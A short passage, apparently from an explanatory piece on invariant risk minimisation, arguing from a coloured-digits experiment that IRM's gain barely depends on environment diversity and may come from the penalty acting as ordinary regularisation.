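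The coloured digits are a better test because the researchers directly varied how much the environments differed. IRM's advantage hardly depended on this diversity, at 8 points when diversity was high and 7 when γ was zero. When γ is zero, colour relates to the label in the same way in every environment, so comparing environments can't reveal which cue is stable. The 7-point gain in that case must have another source, perhaps that the penalty also acts as ordinary regularisation.
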